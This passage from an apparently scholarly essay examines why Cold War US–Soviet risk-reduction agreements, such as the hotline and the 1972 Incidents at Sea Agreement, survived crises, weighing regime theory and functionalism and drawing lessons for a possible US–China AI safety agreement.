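# Why some US–Soviet risk-reduction arrangements survived crises, and what the explanations imply for AI safety agreements

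## Arrangements that outlasted US–Soviet crises

The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted from the late 1940s until 1991, and for most of that time each country could destroy the other with nuclear weapons. Their best-known agreements limited the number of missiles. Lesser-known agreements instead addressed the risk that a collision at sea, a false radar warning or a late message might start a war neither government wanted. Several of these kept working through the worst periods of the relationship. Scholars of international relations disagree about why, and their answers bear on whether today's rivals, above all the United States and China, could keep a limited agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) safety going through a crisis.

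A risk-reduction arrangement is an agreement or channel meant to prevent accidents, misreadings and unintended escalation. It differs from arms control in the ordinary sense because it does not limit the size of either side's forces. The Federation of American Scientists makes the same distinction in its summary of the 1972 naval agreement, noting that the agreement does not directly affect the size, weaponry or structure of either fleet. When the first arrangement was ready in 1963, President Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that broader measures would follow.

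### The six arrangements

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed both governments that their leaders needed a faster way to reach each other. On 20 June 1963 they signed a memorandum setting up the Direct Communications Link, or hotline, which used a teleprinter rather than a telephone. The technical annex, in the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), describes a telegraph circuit from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each government sends messages in its own language, and must keep its end running continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. There is no joint body, so each side names the agencies responsible for its end. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* places the American terminal in the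 Pentagon's National Military Command Center.

The Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971 added duties to the hotline arrangement. The U.S. Department of State's text, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The side whose weapon is involved must immediately try to make it harmless. Each side must also notify the other if missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or signs of interference, when the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Each must give advance notice of missile launches that will leave its territory in the direction of the other. Urgent messages go over the hotline. The agreement has no end date and no standing body, and the parties consult when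 both wish to.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed a practical problem between the American and Soviet navies. By the late 1960s, the growing Soviet fleet was meeting American ships far from home. Aircraft flew close passes, ships bumped each other, and both sides made threatening manoeuvres. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions, which they kept away from political attention. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

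Its rules are concrete, and Raynova (2016) sets out the main ones in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*. Ships must stay well clear of each other and must not break up the other side's formations or hinder ships launching or landing aircraft. Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes, or shine lights onto the other side's bridges. Pilots must approach with the greatest caution and may not perform aerobatics over ships. A protocol of May 1973 extended the ban on simulated attacks to non-military vessels. The Soviets had wanted fixed minimum distances, and according to Moss, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, agreement became possible only when they accepted general rules of conduct instead. The rules leave out encounters between submarines, at American insistence. The navies run the agreement themselves, reporting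 incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals and meeting every year to review how the rules are working.

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, joined by a dedicated facsimile link. The centres pass on the notifications that other agreements require, beginning with the missile-launch notices due under the 1971 and 1972 agreements. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence, and their representatives must meet at least once a year. According to the U.S. Department of State's narrative to the 1987 agreement, the centres have no crisis-management role and do not replace the hotline.

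Before the launch-notification agreement of 31 May 1988, a missile test inside a country's own borders, or one flying away from the other side, might require no notice. The agreement requires each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice stays valid for four days. The agreement, as published by the U.S. Department of State, creates no new body because the notices travel through the existing centres. Such notices matter, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), because a country that sees an unexpected launch could take it for part of a pre-emptive attack.

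The last of the six, the Dangerous Military Activities Agreement, extended the naval idea to all the armed forces. The two chiefs of staff signed it on 12 June 1989, to take effect on 1 January 1990. The treaty text in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990) covers four activities: straying into the other side's territory by mistake or in an emergency, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, hampering the other side's forces inside a jointly agreed "special caution area", and interfering with command networks. Local commanders must try to establish radio contact and stop the dangerous activity, and a Joint Military Commission meets at least yearly to consider compliance. The agreement deals with unintended acts, and officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*, that they had not designed it to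 prevent a deliberate shooting like the one that destroyed a South Korean airliner in 1983.

### The crises

That airliner was one of five shocks that recur in discussions of these arrangements:

- In October 1973 Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel, and the superpowers backed opposite sides.
- In December 1979 Soviet forces invaded Afghanistan.
- On 13 December 1981 Poland's communist government, a Soviet ally, imposed martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union.
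- On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island. All 269 people aboard died, among them a member of the US Congress, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Death of Korean Air Lines Flight 007* describes US–Soviet tension reaching new heights.
- On 24 March 1985, a date given in Military Times' *Officer remembered 30 years after Cold War killing* (2015), a Soviet soldier shot Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer observing Soviet forces in East Germany. US Army investigators concluded that the killing was "officially condoned, if not directly ordered" by the Soviet leadership, according to *The Last American Killed During the Cold War Was an Army Major* (2026).

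Only the hotline, the Accidents Measures Agreement and the Incidents at Sea Agreement existed during these crises. The other three arrangements date from 1987 to 1989, when relations were improving, so they provide no evidence about how an arrangement survived the invasion of Afghanistan or the shooting down of flight 007. That leaves only three cases, and much of what scholars know about them concerns the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

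The United States and the Soviet Union improved the hotline during one of the angriest years of the late Cold War. The United States had already used it in the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again in the 1973 war. Talks on adding a facsimile capability opened in Moscow in August 1983, only weeks before the loss of flight 007. Talks resumed in Washington in January 1984, and the two sides signed that July, according to the U.S. Department of State's narrative to the 1984 hotline agreement.

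The long decline in US–Russian relations has since tested the younger arrangements too. Russia Matters lists the centres and the 1989 agreement as still in force in January 2020, along with the three older arrangements. In December 2024 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that both countries still notified each other of launches (Reuters, *Russia, US warn each other about planned launches of intercontinental ballistic missiles*, 2024). That is one side's account, but he had no obvious reason to overstate US cooperation.

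A crisis gives each government a reason to leave a risk-reduction arrangement, but it also makes the accidents that the arrangement is meant to prevent more dangerous. According to an Air University review, historian David Winkler's book on incidents at sea shows that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as despite it. An arrangement may therefore survive because a crisis makes it more useful, or because it is too minor for anyone to bother attacking.

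### Measuring durability

Durability is how far an arrangement goes on working through a crisis. "Working" can mean at least four things.

The weakest test of survival is whether an agreement legally remains in force. Most of these agreements have no end date, and a party must give a year's written notice to leave the 1987 or 1988 agreement, so an agreement would pass this test even if both sides ignored it.

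A stronger test is whether the parties hold the meetings they promised. It can be applied to the naval agreement, the centres and the 1989 agreement, which all call for yearly meetings, but not to the hotline, which requires none. It can also reveal problems that the legal test misses. For example, Moss mentions breaks of several years in the naval reviews, although the navies met in July 2017 and, according to the U.S. Navy (2021), again in Moscow in May 2021.

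Conduct is closest to the arrangements' purpose but hardest to observe. A government can tell whether a launch notice arrived, but whether an aircraft's approach was dangerous is a matter of judgement, and often each side has only its own crew's account. The main duties in the 1971 agreement apply only in rare emergencies, so a decade without known violations could mean that both sides complied fully or that no such emergency arose.

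The fourth test is whether the format stays the same, including the place, the rank of the delegations, the length of the visit, and the dinners and excursions. Even seemingly trivial changes can matter. The Soviets pulled out of the naval talks planned for June 1985 after Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger dropped the social events, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*.

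An arrangement can pass some of these tests while failing others. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, describes an example from after the invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans alleged six violations of the naval agreement between 11 and 18 April, and two more incidents followed before the end of the month. The agreement stayed in force, and the annual review went ahead in Moscow in May after an argument in the Pentagon about postponing it. But the Americans refused the customary lavish outings beyond the capital. On the American account, the agreement passed the legal and meeting tests but failed on conduct and format. The plainer format continued in 1981, when Soviet visitors went to the Smithsonian museums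 and a home and garden shop in the Virginia suburbs, whereas in 1979 they had toured New York and Newport.

Insulation differs from durability. An arrangement is insulated when hostility elsewhere in the relationship does not disrupt it. The navies tried to insulate theirs. A second U.S. Naval Institute article describes how officers stamped the review papers for American and Soviet eyes only and kept the meetings away from the press. At one review in the mid-1980s, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promised to punish him. In 1980, the Soviet delegates also appealed for insulation, repeatedly reminding the Americans that it was not the Soviet navy that had invaded Afghanistan.

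Yet an arrangement can last without being well insulated from wider disputes. After the destruction of flight 007, the Soviet navy harassed the American and Japanese ships searching for wreckage. The United States protested through the channel the agreement provided, and the harassment stopped. Winkler (2016), in *Trust Began with a Lie*, quotes an American admiral who found the Soviets at the 1984 review doing everything possible to restore confidence. These are the memories of American officers who valued the agreement, and Soviet participants might have told the story differently. Still, the officers describe damage followed by repair, and a good explanation of durability has to cover that as well as the cases where no damage occurred.

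An arrangement's durability also does not prove that it did much good. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, which is some evidence that the naval agreement helped. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition* is less favourable, saying that each government wanted fewer incidents on terms that suited its own strategy and that the agreement did not ease the tension between them.

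### Four explanations

International relations scholars offer four main explanations for why such arrangements last. Security-regime theorists argue that rival states keep restraining themselves when shared principles, norms, rules and procedures lead each to expect restraint from the other. Functionalists argue that politically divided states can cooperate on a specific technical task if they keep it separate from their political disputes. Scholars of bureaucratic politics argue that an arrangement lasts when the agencies that run it benefit from it and can defend it in bargaining with other officials in their government. The fourth explanation is based on tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a state cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, responding in kind to both cooperation and breaches.

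The naval agreement fits all four explanations. Both governments feared an accidental war, the subject was technical, the two navies ran the talks, and each navy could see and respond to what the other's ships did. It is therefore impossible to tell from the agreement's survival alone which of these features mattered.

A new arrangement may meet only some of the conditions these explanations rely on. Suppose the United States and China agreed to tell each other about serious AI accidents. Both might fear such an accident but have no agency with a long-standing stake in the agreement, so there would be more grounds for hope under security-regime theory than under bureaucratic politics. The work might be technical, as functionalists would want, while the technology itself was central to the rivalry. And if neither side could tell whether the other had hidden an accident or had none to report,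 tit-for-tat would be hard to follow, because neither would know whether the other had cooperated.

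## How security-regime theory explains durability

Scholars first developed the idea of a regime to explain cooperation on trade and money, where governments often kept to common rules even though no world authority could force them to. A 1982 special issue of the journal *International Organization* collected the main arguments, and one article in it gave reasons to doubt that the idea worked for military affairs.

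### What counts as a regime

In *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, Krasner (1982) defines a regime as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" in one area of international relations. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct. Norms are standards of behaviour, expressed as rights and obligations. Rules require or forbid specific actions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out joint choices.

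The Incidents at Sea Agreement has all four elements of a regime. Its principles are that a collision or a mistaken attack could start a war, and that both navies may use the high seas. Its norm is that each navy may operate near the other but must not endanger it. Its rules include bans on simulated attacks and aerobatics. Its procedures are the reports through naval attachés and the yearly review.

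The four parts overlap in practice. In their critical review of the field, *Theories of International Regimes*, Haggard and Simmons (1987) complain that principles blur into norms and that norms are hard to tell from rules. For example, the duty to stay well clear of the other side's ships could be a norm or a rule. The distinctions are still useful because Krasner uses them to assess how badly a regime has been damaged.

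A regime changes internally when governments adopt new rules under the same principles and norms, as they did with the 1973 protocol on non-military vessels. If they abandon the principles and norms, the old regime ends. Short of that, a regime weakens when conduct departs more and more from what it requires. Krasner illustrates this with the protection of diplomats. Spies who pose as diplomats weaken that regime, but they work in secret, which suggests that their governments do not dispute the principle. When groups acting with the Iranian government's approval seized American diplomats, they challenged the principle.

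By this standard, the Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's violation at a naval review was upholding the regime, though a simple count of violations would not show this. But Krasner concedes that such judgements are never easy, since they depend on both the act and how the parties understand it.

*The Demand for International Regimes* (Keohane, 1982) also distinguishes an agreement, which may be a single deal, from a regime, which is the standing framework that makes deals easier to reach. Krasner adds that conduct based only on short-term calculation does not count as regime behaviour. States in a regime give up some gains now because they expect others to do the same later, even where nothing specifically obliges them to. This rough balance of favours over time, called diffuse reciprocity, is difficult for two countries with nuclear missiles aimed at each other.

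### Jervis's doubts about security

Robert Jervis, the political scientist who wrote the 1982 issue's article on security, thought regimes were much harder to establish in security than in economics. One reason is that security is often competitive. Two countries can both gain from trade, but a weapon that makes one safer may make the other less safe. Mistakes are also more dangerous. A government that keeps its tariffs low while its partner cheats loses some money and can retaliate next year, but one that trusts the wrong rival may lose a war. Finally, a state cannot easily tell how much security it has or needs, so it may seek a margin of safety that its rival finds threatening.

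Jervis therefore set demanding conditions. The great powers must be satisfied enough with the status quo to prefer a regulated world to one in which each acts alone. Each must believe that the others value mutual security too, and none may think that expansion is the best way to be safe. All of them must see war and the unrestrained pursuit of security as damaging to themselves. Krasner's summary of the argument also lists substantial effects on other areas of policy.

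A shared fear of nuclear war does not meet these conditions by itself. Jervis pointed out that either side can prevent all-out war on its own by backing down. Each government is therefore tempted to press ahead and leave the other to back down.

His positive example was the Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed their relations after Napoleon's defeat in 1815. They moderated their competition because they expected the others to do the same. They still pursued their own interests, but took a broader and longer view of them than states usually do.

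Later historians and political scientists have questioned even this example. Lindley describes Matthew Rendall's balance-of-power explanation of Russian diplomacy during the Greek revolt of the 1820s, although Rendall accepted that the great powers were content with the status quo. Korina Kagan went further, finding enough power politics in the Greek case to cast doubt on the Concert as the leading example of a security regime. The Concert may also be a poor model for other periods. In *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, Humphreys quotes Jervis's later view that concerts arise only after a major war against a would-be dominant power, which seems to rule out building one to prevent such a war.

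Jervis concluded that the superpowers of his day had no security regime. They observed some restraints, but their rules and norms had little force of their own because they reflected power and interest so directly. He took the same view of the limits observed in the Korean War. Krasner reports that Jervis thought rules such as not bombing the enemy's sanctuaries rested on short-term calculation, and that behaviour changed when interests and power did.

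Yet he suggested that the most important factor was how sharply the parties' interests conflicted, and some security issues involve less conflict than some economic ones.

### Regimes in parts of a hostile relationship

Nye (1987), in *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, accepts that no regime governed the superpowers' security relationship as a whole, but argues that regimes existed for some issues within it and constrained both governments. His argument is useful for studying risk-reduction arrangements because each covers only a small part of the rivalry.

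Nye connects these regimes with two kinds of learning. In simple learning, a government finds a better means to a goal it already had. In complex learning, it changes its priorities because officials have recognised that some of their aims conflict. A navy shows simple learning if it trains its pilots to fly closer passes without crashing, and complex learning if it decides that close passes are not worth the risk of war.

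Nye examines five nuclear areas and finds that the degree of learning varied. The main lesson about destructive power was that a nuclear war would defeat any purpose for which a government might fight it. Accepting this is complex learning because it means giving up victory as a goal. Not all officials accepted it. Nye quotes a Soviet general, Talenskii, who in 1965 called it a dangerous illusion to think that thermonuclear war could still serve politics, but a lieutenant colonel named Rybkin warned that ruling out victory would lead to "moral disarmament".

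Control problems include accidental launches and clashes that no leader ordered, so the hotline and the naval agreement belong in this area. Some of the learning was technical. Nye cites a 1986 conference on permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without authorisation. A hotline, however, makes sense only to a government that has learned the more complex lesson that its safety depends partly on how well its rival controls its own forces.

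Because both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, they shared an interest in limiting proliferation, the spread of those weapons to more countries. By 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was praising the non-proliferation regime as an "effective instrument of peace".

Arms-race stability depends on whether each side can stop building weapons without fearing that it will fall behind. To understand this, officials had to accept that building more missiles might provoke a response that left their own country no safer. Nye draws on a paper by Condoleezza Rice that describes SALT, the talks on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, as a limited security regime.

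The fifth area, deterrent force structure, concerns which weapons each side keeps and how it bases them. The US Air Force decided that it might be safe enough to keep rail-mobile missiles in garrisons after watching the Soviets do so with their SS-24. This was simple learning, because the Americans copied a method without changing their aim. It required no norm shared with the Soviet Union, so learning does not always produce a regime.

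In Nye's account, shared knowledge makes a regime's rules easier to agree on, and working under the rules adds to that knowledge. This suggests that regimes may last partly because the knowledge behind them survives political crises. A quarrel over Afghanistan or Poland, for example, gives neither navy a reason to forget what a collision might lead to.

The lesson may take years to learn, though. *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?* (Nye 2011) describes governments as learning slowly from knowledge, study and experience. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a government has learned anything, because one that has learned restraint may behave much like one that is waiting for a better moment. Nye cites writers who doubted that the Soviets had learned.

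### Why a regime can outlive its original causes

Learning may explain why rivals want rules, but not why they keep them once circumstances change. To explain that, Keohane starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that independent parties could reach efficient bargains if the law makes clear who is liable for harm, everyone has perfect information, and deals cost nothing to arrange. Governments never have all three conditions, so they miss deals that would benefit everyone, and a framework that supplies some of what is missing is worth some sacrifice.

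Keohane expects a regime to form only if making separate deals would take more effort than setting up a framework and making the same deals within it. Suppose that settling a naval incident takes 10 units of effort from scratch and 4 under an agreement, and that negotiating the agreement takes 30. The agreement saves 6 units per incident, so it is worth negotiating only if the navies expect more than five incidents. Once they have signed, they can't recover the 30 units. If upkeep takes no effort, the agreement is then worth keeping even if they expect only one more incident.

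The same reasoning supports Keohane's conclusion in *After Hegemony* that regimes in general are easier to maintain than to create. They therefore need not decay when the dominant power that helped create them declines.

A government needs to know what its partner intends and whether the partner would keep an agreement when doing so became awkward. Formal negotiating positions reveal little of this, and officials learn more by meeting regularly. When American officers heard the Soviet admiral admit that his pilot was at fault, they had some reason to think the pilot had not been following orders from Moscow. A formal exchange of protests would probably not have revealed that.

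As the participants find such information useful, their demand for the arrangement grows. For a time, this can outweigh the growing difficulty of maintaining it. Keohane borrows a model of cooperation among firms from the economist Oliver Williamson, in which communication and cooperation encourage each other, so the firms can settle at a high or a low level of both. Reaching the high level takes much better conditions than staying there, and only a severe deterioration pushes the firms back down. Regimes may therefore change long after the power and interests that first supported them have changed.

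Applying this reasoning to a crisis means adding a domestic political loss to the naval example. A government that sends officers to dine with a rival whose troops have just invaded a neighbour will lose support at home. Suppose this loss equals 20 units and the navies expect two incidents in the coming year. The agreement saves only 12 units, so the government should suspend it. But if the crisis brings more ships into contact and the navies expect four incidents, the agreement saves 24 units and the government should keep it. The outcome depends on whether the crisis adds more to the political loss from cooperating or to the danger of not cooperating.

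Keohane was writing mainly about economic regimes, and part of his argument makes it harder to extend the theory to the superpowers. He expects governments that shield their decisions from outsiders to have more trouble taking part in regimes, because other governments cannot judge their intentions. The Soviet government was extremely closed. He also expects cooperation to suffer when an issue becomes prominent in domestic politics. The naval reviews reduced both problems a little by letting two closed militaries learn something about each other while keeping the subject out of the newspapers.

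Keohane also expects more demand for regimes with regular procedures, because they provide more information. This implies that the naval agreement, with its yearly review, should have been more likely to last than the 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement, which requires no regular meetings. The hotline fits this argument less well. It reveals little about the other side's intentions in ordinary times, yet the two governments agreed to improve it in 1984, when relations were very bad. They probably valued it for use in rare emergencies.

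### Does the regime add anything?

Realists, who explain states' behaviour by their power and interests, doubt that the concept of a regime adds anything. Susan Strange, whom Krasner quotes, wrote that arrangements "dignified by the label regime are only too easily upset" when bargaining power or perceptions of national interest change. After the Cold War, Mearsheimer was similarly sceptical of Western policymakers' faith in institutions as a means to peace.

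A realist would explain the naval agreement by the two governments' interests. Both wanted to avoid an accidental war in 1972 and still did in 1980 and 1983, so they showed the same restraint. On this view, "regime" is only a name for that restraint.

The rules might also be just a convention. Arthur Stein, another contributor to the 1982 issue, separated situations in which each side gains by cheating from those in which both sides mainly want to avoid the same disaster. When both mainly want to avoid a disaster, a simple rule may be enough, as it is when everyone drives on the right. Two ships on a collision course are in much the same position as two cars. Krasner, however, doubts that such a rule is a regime unless some principle or norm lies behind it.

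Regime explanations can also be circular, as Haggard and Simmons warn. A scholar who infers a norm from the fact that ships keep apart cannot then use that norm to explain why they keep apart. Haggard and Simmons also criticise Keohane's later work for treating the post-war oil market as partly governed by a regime, when American interests and power were enough to explain the outcome of the 1956 Suez crisis. Written rules reduce the risk of circularity because a scholar can establish what the navies promised before looking at what they did.

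Most contributors to the 1982 issue accepted much of the realist case. In the position Krasner calls "modified structural", power and interests usually explain behaviour directly, and regimes matter only where states acting separately would produce a result none of them wants. This describes the situation at sea fairly well. Neither navy wanted a collision, but each wanted a close look at the other's exercises, and on a given day a captain might gain by moving closer.

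The history before 1972 supports this reply. Both governments already feared an accidental war in the late 1960s, yet their ships and aircraft kept endangering each other. If a common interest were enough to produce restraint, it should have done so then. The fall in incidents that Navy Secretary Lehman described in 1985 therefore suggests that the rules and reviews helped, but does not prove it, because relations also improved in 1972 and both navies had by then gained years of experience operating near each other.

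In a later published exchange with Nau and Schweller, Jervis suggested that habit was one way institutions might have an effect. He thought it was worth taking seriously, though not a strong force where vital interests were concerned.

Researchers can test the two views against cases in which keeping a rule went against a state's short-term interest. Haggard and Simmons treat compliance in such cases as a particularly telling measure of a regime's strength. Suppose a Soviet captain could have driven off an American observer at little risk, but held back because the agreement forbade it. Realists would find his restraint hard to explain. Evidence that captains kept the rules only when it suited them would count against the regime account.

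According to American accounts, the Soviet navy failed this test at least twice, in the Barents Sea in April 1980 and during the search for the wreckage of flight 007 in 1983. In both cases it seems to have put a short-term interest ahead of the rules.

The Soviet navy's response to the American protest in 1983 fits the theory better, because the harassment stopped. A realist could reply that Moscow feared a clash or no longer cared about the search. Soviet records of the decision would help settle this. Keohane's mechanism was at work if officials worried about losing the agreement itself, but the realist explanation is enough if they discussed only the danger of a clash that week.

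A large shift in power provides another test. In a dissertation with case studies of the Concert of Europe, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and NATO, Choi argues that states which gain power will flout old rules, as far as their new strength allows, if others refuse their demands. After the Soviet collapse in 1991, the US Navy had much less to fear from Russia's and so less reason to accept limits on its own conduct. Yet the naval agreement stayed in force and the two navies kept meeting, though with long breaks. Keohane's argument would predict that rules lag behind a shift in power in this way, but the case supports it only weakly because the rules were very little burden to the stronger navy.

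### When the theory predicts insulation

Jervis's conditions, applied to a sub-issue as Nye proposes, suggest that hostility elsewhere should leave an arrangement undisturbed provided that both governments want to avoid the particular hazard and each believes the other does too. The invasion of Afghanistan changed many Americans' view of Soviet aims in the world, but it gave them no reason to think the Soviet navy wanted collisions. A government that deliberately used danger at sea to pressure its rival would not meet these conditions, whatever rules it had signed.

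The arrangement must also keep supplying information during the crisis. Cancelling a meeting removes some of the evidence on which each side bases its expectations, even if it seems like a harmless way to show displeasure. The next violation is then harder to interpret, and officials are more likely to assume the worst.

An arrangement is also more likely to last if the officials who handle it are not the ones handling the wider dispute. Keohane argues that governments tend to organise themselves around the way issues are grouped internationally. An agency that would lose from a bargain across two regimes is unlikely to support it merely because another agency says it is good for the country. This makes issue linkage, in which conduct on one issue depends on conduct on another, harder to arrange.

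Keohane also argues that a state gains less by cheating when a relationship covers many issues, because the victim can retaliate on any of them. An arrangement that is well insulated from other issues loses much of that protection, so it works best where each side can see violations for itself and respond within the arrangement, as navies often can when their ships are close together.

The theory predicts that rules will be poorly insulated from a crisis that involves the activity they govern. The search for the wreckage of flight 007 was such a crisis, because it brought the political dispute into waters where the two navies were operating side by side. The theory predicts more insulation from the invasion of Afghanistan, which did not change the risk of a collision at sea. It therefore does not explain why the Americans cut the customary outings from the naval review meetings of 1980 and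 1981.

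## How functionalism explains durability

Functionalism holds that an arrangement lasts through a crisis because the people who run it have a practical job that still needs doing when their governments quarrel. This offers a simple explanation for the cancelled outings. The US Navy had to discuss near-collisions with the Soviet navy regardless of events in Afghanistan, so the talks continued. Showing Soviet admirals around New York was not necessary, so the Americans could cancel it to register their anger.

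### Mitrany's proposal

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, when plans for a post-war world federation were popular. He thought governments might hand over particular jobs, one at a time, to international bodies that could do them better, but would refuse to give up their sovereignty in a single constitution. None of his essays sets out the whole theory, as *Consensus and Conflict in Functionalism* (1971) notes, so later scholars have had to piece it together.

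Mitrany started from the observation that many activities cross borders. Hammarlund (2003), in *Liberal Internationalism and the Decline of the State*, quotes his complaint about the "political amputations" that governments perform when they cut such activities off at the border. Mitrany wanted each activity to run as one unit as far as it naturally extended. His early examples included aviation and radio, and in the 1960s he also stressed nuclear weapons.

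Under functionalism, an organization's task should determine its form. Railways need a body that covers a continent, while aviation and broadcasting need one that covers the world. These bodies need not have the same members or powers. The US–Soviet arrangements also varied by task. The hotline needed only two terminals and people to staff them, so it had no committee. The naval agreement needed officers to compare accounts of what had happened at sea, so it had a yearly review.

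For functionalists, an arrangement is weak only if its form does not suit its task, and a hotline can do its job without an annual conference. Keohane's version of regime theory, by contrast, implies that arrangements without meetings should be weaker because they supply less information.

Mitrany also wanted to leave the work to technicians. He made no provision for democratic control of the new bodies because he assumed that their policies would be "technically self-determined", as Theiler (2022) puts it in *International functionalism and democracy*. He thought a competent person could work out what to do from the facts of the job. For example, engineers joining two railway networks would have to choose the track width on technical grounds, whatever their ideology.

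Hammarlund finds a basic weakness in Mitrany's scheme. Mitrany hoped functional bodies would erode the sovereignty of states, but he relied on states to set up those bodies and give them their powers, and states would remain the highest authority. If the bodies worked well, people might conclude that states were managing the world's business competently. This is a serious problem for a theory of how states decline. It matters less for the hotline, which nobody expected to erode Soviet sovereignty, but the hotline still depends on governments, which can withdraw their technicians at any time.

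### Separability and spread

Mitrany makes two claims that later writers have often treated as one. The first, separability, is that technical work can stay apart from political conflict. The second, spread, is that successful cooperation on one task leads to cooperation on others.

Cooperation could spread in two ways. One task may create a need for another, as when a body that runs railways must coordinate with one that runs ports. People may also come to value the agencies that serve them, and so become less attached to the idea that only their own state can serve them. Early writers compared this spread to ripples from a pebble dropped in a pond. *Consensus and Conflict in Functionalism* traces the image to Paul Reinsch's 1911 book on international public unions, such as the one that coordinates postal services.

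Durability requires only separability. An arrangement can keep doing the same small job for decades without leading to anything else, as the hotline more or less did. The wider hostility of the early 1980s is therefore evidence against the claim that cooperation spreads, but it does not show that functionalism cannot explain why the naval agreement lasted. The agreement did eventually serve as a model in 1989, when the chiefs of staff extended its approach to all the armed forces, but this took seventeen years and happened when relations were already improving. The political thaw may well explain the extension better than the navies' success does.

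The two claims can even work against each other. Suppose officials in Washington had believed that naval cooperation would gradually improve the whole relationship with Moscow. Supporters of better relations would have had a reason to promote the naval talks, but officials who thought the Soviets did not deserve better relations would have had a reason to stop them. The technical meetings would then have become a political dispute. The naval agreement was probably safer because few people outside the two navies expected much from it.

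### Haas on experts and interests

The political scientist Ernst Haas, in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964, reissued 2008), kept part of Mitrany's theory and revised the rest. He denied that technical and political interests can be cleanly separated. Governments take up welfare tasks only after making political decisions, in which power weighs heavily. Experts matter, but mostly when they speak for organised groups that can press a government for what they want.

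In Haas's version, cooperation on one task leads to cooperation on another only when unions, employers, ministries or other organised interests decide that they would gain from it, so its spread is no longer automatic. Scholars call this revised theory neo-functionalism and have applied it mostly to European integration.

Haas's own case was the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards for working conditions and gives seats to employers and workers as well as governments. The Soviet Union's return in 1954 set off a quarrel about who counted as an employer, despite the ILO's seemingly technical work. Western employers objected that the manager of a Soviet state factory was really a government official. Any answer about who counted implied a view on whether communism had abolished private employers or merely replaced them with the state.

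*Consensus and Conflict in Functionalism* summarises the three stages by which Haas measured an international organisation's progress. An organisation has autonomy when it gains some powers of its own, and authority when governments treat its recommendations as binding even if they do not fully agree. It has legitimacy when governments or individuals also come to think its values are right.

The naval agreement ranks very low on this scale because it created no organisation that could acquire powers, yet it outlasted the Soviet Union. Haas was trying to explain how international bodies grow, but an arrangement may last because it does not grow into something a government would want to resist. His account of interests is more useful here than his three stages, because it suggests asking who would lose if an arrangement stopped and whether they could do anything about it.

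### Claude's objection

Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organisation, made the best-known case against functionalism in *Swords into Plowshares*. He disputed the claim that cooperation spreads like ripples from a pebble dropped in a pond. In a passage quoted in *Consensus and Conflict in Functionalism*, he argued that this image "begs some very big questions", because ripples travel outwards only if the water is calm to begin with, and international relations were not calm.

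Claude's objection to separability is more damaging to the functionalist account of durability. He doubted that governments would set aside their conflicts when their representatives worked on a technical problem. More and more issues were becoming political in the twentieth century, and he saw no reason why technical ones should be exempt. On this view, technical cooperation stays separate from politics only as long as politicians choose to leave it alone, so its separateness does not explain why it survives.

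A French reassessment, *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international* (roughly, "What is left of international functionalism?"), makes a related criticism. It argues that Mitrany overstated how rational international behaviour is, and that his faith in common needs ultimately implies that experts can settle political conflicts through debate.

Functionalists have a good reply to both critics, though it means giving up some of what Mitrany believed. Theiler argues that the assumption about technically self-determined policies is an addition to functionalist logic, not part of its core. If so, a functionalist can admit that experts disagree, have national loyalties and make some political choices. Separability then means only that their disagreements concern the task in hand. American and Soviet officers argued about whether to fix minimum distances between ships and whether to include submarines.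 Both questions were political in the ordinary sense, because they affected what each navy could do in a war, but the officers could argue about them without first settling who was to blame for the Cold War.

Under this weaker claim, separability can also vary from one task to another, and negotiators can improve it through drafting. The subjects that remained in the 1972 agreement were separable partly because the two sides had dropped both submarines and fixed distances.

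But if negotiators make a subject separable by removing whatever is in dispute, an arrangement may last because it doesn't cover the most dangerous encounters. For example, a collision between submarines could have been at least as serious as one between destroyers.

### Seamanship and seismology

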